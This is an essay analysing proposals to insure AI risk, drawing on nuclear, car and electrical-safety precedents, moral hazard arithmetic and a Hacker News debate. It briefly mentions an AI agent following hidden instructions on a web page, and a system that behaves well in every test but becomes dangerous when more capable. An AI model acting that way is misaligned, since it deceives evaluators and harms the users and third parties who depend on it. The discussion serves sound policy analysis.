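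Underwriters Laboratories is a closer match for AIUC. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from insurers, who were losing money to electrical fires. The laboratory tested products that manufacturers submitted, and those that passed could carry its mark. Insurers clearly helped to create a lasting system of tests. But cities were also writing electrical safety rules into law, so the laboratory's effect on fires is hard to separate from the effect of those laws. The laboratory also did not sell insurance, whereas AIUC sells both the certificate and the policy.

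There is better evidence that insurers made cars safer, although often by means other than insurance policies. Trout notes that car insurers developed crashworthiness tests long before the federal road safety agency did. Crash ratings let buyers compare models, which gives manufacturers a reason to redesign cars that score badly. Insurers also lobbied the government to require airbags in new cars. This helped bring about regulation, which the founders present as the slower alternative.

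The policies themselves have had mixed effects on driving. Trout cites work by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers bought insurance, meaning that people tend to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. He also cites a study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still. Insurance seems to work much better when the insurer can see what the customer is doing, which is a good argument for AIUC's repeated tests.

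### What happened with nuclear power

The founders' nuclear example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators of American nuclear plants to carry private insurance, capped their liability and promised government money for losses above the private coverage. According to Trout, nobody would insure the plants in the industry's early days until the government pushed insurers to do it. The insurers then took the work seriously. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

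The Three Mile Island accident still happened, which Trout concedes is a fair point for sceptics, though nobody knows how many such accidents there would have been without the insurer. Most of the improvements he describes came after the accident. The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own. An operator must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the mutual, and INPO's inspections now affect its premiums.

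Trout takes this as evidence that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside investors. A mutual's policyholders pay for one another's accidents, so they have good reason to watch one another. But the accident had also frightened the industry and brought the threat of stricter regulation, which would have pushed operators in the same direction. INPO once forced out two executives at a plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. This worked because the regulator could revoke the company's licence.

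The timing of the payments may matter too. In 1975, Congress added a second layer of cover, under which every operator would help pay for a major accident at any plant, but only after it happened. Trout points out that the operators did not form a mutual or an effective body to police themselves until they had experienced Three Mile Island and begun paying premiums in advance. An AI backstop that collects money only after a disaster could fail to change behaviour for the same reason.

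### Twenty-five actions and a backstop

The founders propose 25 actions, on a scale of over $100 billion in five years. They want model developers to have $25 billion of cover, with the government as a backstop for losses too large for private insurers. That cover would be 500 times the $50 million limit reported for AIUC's policies. It also exceeds the $20 billion that Trout gives as the commercial insurance market's limit, so at least $5 billion would have to come from elsewhere, such as a mutual that the developers fund themselves.

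The essay also helps to explain Kvist's $500 billion forecast. In the essay, $500 billion is what businesses will spend on AI by 2030, alongside $5 trillion of investment in data centres. This matches the version in Inc., so Fortune's figure for the insurance market was very likely a mix-up.

A backstop can create moral hazard of its own. Suppose private insurers cover the first $10 billion of a $60 billion disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The private insurers' expected loss is $10 million a year and the government's is $50 million. If the government charges nothing for its share, the developer's premium reflects only a sixth of the risk. Trout calls it "charity hazard" when the prospect of a bailout makes a company less careful. Requiring private insurers to pay first reduces the problem, but the developer still has too little reason to prevent the largest losses.

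CSIS also recommends that Congress prepare, in stages, a federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson for AI losses that hit many companies at once. The backstop would cover only losses that private insurers cannot absorb. CSIS's first priority is better data on the frequency and size of losses, because its other recommendations depend on that data. This is sensible, since the government would otherwise be taking on a risk that nobody had measured.

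### Four objections on Hacker News

An account called brdd posted the essay on Hacker News and answered some of its critics, writing as "we". The same account posted an essay from Brandon Wang's personal site in February 2026, according to another copied discussion on frontpage. Wang is therefore the most likely owner, but anyone can post a link, and whoever wrote the replies did not give a name. The replies are safer to treat as a defence of the founders' shared position than as Wang's own words.

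The most detailed criticism came from janalsncm, who doubted that anyone could price a catastrophe. An insurer needs to know how much the event would cost and how likely it is, and it knows neither for an AI disaster that has never happened. The account replied that pricing any new risk is hard, but that with AI an insurer can run simulations, attack the system in tests and study existing data. It added that someone always carries the risk, and suggested that private markets cover the first $10 billion or more in losses before the government steps in.

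An insurer that limits its payout to $10 billion doesn't need to know whether the disaster would cost $50 billion or $5 trillion, but it still needs to know the probability. At 1 in 1,000 a year, its expected annual loss is $10 million, and at 1 in 100 it is $100 million. AIUC's tests give little idea of how often ordinary attacks will happen, and even less of how often a model will help to cause a national emergency.

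Trout looked at how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, pandemics, terrorism and large cyberattacks. He found that they do fairly well with dangers they have thought of, even when the numbers are uncertain. But insurers were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long COVID-19 lockdowns, and suffered ruinous losses. After 2001, affordable terrorism cover became scarce. He adds that neither governments nor markets had foreseen those events, so it isn't clear who would have done better. Still, it would be unwise to rely on insurance premiums to reveal an AI danger that nobody has imagined.

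The same critic expected insurance to make companies take bigger risks. The account replied that insurers have many ways to manage moral hazard, such as making the customer pay part of each loss. A developer that has to pay the first $1 billion of any claim still has $1 billion to lose. Trout's evidence suggests that managing moral hazard works better for some risks than for others. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for rare and very costly ones, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. He explains that insurers work harder to prevent losses when a single claim could ruin them.

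Janalsncm compared insurance against human extinction to a policy for Russian roulette. The account conceded the point for losses that money cannot repair, but argued that insurers can price smaller catastrophes, and that the audits and standards used to prevent those would also reduce many existential risks. That is plausible when the same safeguard helps with both, as better protection against the theft of a model might. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well in every test and becomes dangerous only when it is far more capable. Janalsncm answered that governments ban bioweapons research rather than pricing its risk, and the account did not reply.

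Another reader, xmprt, pointed out that insurance only restrains companies that suffer when things go wrong. If the public bears the damage, a developer has nothing to insure. The account agreed and said that insurers could insist on good practices, clarify who is liable and leave the developer to pay part of the loss. But an insurer can clarify liability only in its own contracts, and courts and legislatures decide whether a developer owes anything to third parties harmed by its model. A reader called Animats thought that large class actions would be necessary, but got no reply.

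This last objection is the most serious, because it applies even if insurers can price the risk perfectly. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $25 billion of damage. The expected damage is $250 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, or $250 million on full insurance. If the law required it to buy that insurance, the safeguard would cut its premium by $250 million a year, and the company would pay for the safeguard. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and the usual remedy is compulsory insurance.

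Strict legal liability can also keep insurers honest. Trout warns that an insurer can reduce its payments either by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame. He cites research on cyber insurance in which insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information after a breach. Clear and strict rules about who must pay leave insurers less to gain from helping customers avoid blame.

### Which AI risks suit insurance?

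Trout concludes that insurance could make the leading AI developers safer, but probably not without government intervention. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised mutual insurer. He expects much less benefit from insuring small risks or accidents that harm a product's own customers, because those customers can already punish a company for a bad product by leaving.

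AIUC's current business looks quite different from this, because companies that sell agents buy its policies voluntarily, mostly to cover everyday product failures, and do not own the insurers behind them. By Trout's reasoning, insurance adds least to safety in such cases. AIUC does have one advantage he recognises, specialisation, which even sceptics accept can make insurers good at preventing losses. Insurers could also learn enough from its first policies to take on larger risks later, as Kvist hopes, but success with customer-service agents would not show that the flywheel can restrain the developers of the most powerful models.

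There are also signs that the flywheel could work in reverse. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that agents' abilities appear to be improving faster than their reliability, which makes them harder to insure. Insurers may then exclude AI from more policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to reduce it. CSIS wants state and federal officials to start addressing this problem before the current exclusions become standard terms.

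LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a different case for compulsory insurance. Several proposed laws would rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that certify AI developers. Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five of them, and a certificate would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, which gives the certifiers a reason to be lenient. An insurer has more reason to be strict because it loses money when its assessment is wrong.

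That supports the founders' argument for insurance but weakens the case for the certificates AIUC sells without a policy. Legal protection for certified companies could also make insurance less attractive, since a company that expects to win in court needs it less.

### Wang's own writing on AI risk

Wang has also written about AI risk on his own, in *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*. In this early 2026 essay, he describes using OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's computer and can browse the web and manage accounts. He does not mention AIUC or insurance.

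Wang mainly argues that all delegation involves risk. A human assistant needs access to private information to be useful, and could misuse it, lose it or be tricked into giving it away. An AI agent poses different risks, such as following hidden instructions on a web page or making mistakes. Wang thinks risk and usefulness largely rise together, so the people who get the most from these agents are also the most exposed. He kept his own agent on a separate machine, limited the sites it could visit and made it ask before sending a text message, but he still gave it access that he expected would make most security professionals wince.

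Some Hacker News readers thought this was reckless. One argued that the law offers some protection against a dishonest human assistant, but that no bank or insurer would pay if an agent emptied the account. Wang asks whether the value justifies the risk for the person using the agent. That is reasonable when the user bears the loss, but a company's agent can also harm people who never agreed to the risk. Wang admits that his caution did not keep up with the growing benefits, and a business under pressure from competitors may find it even harder to be careful.
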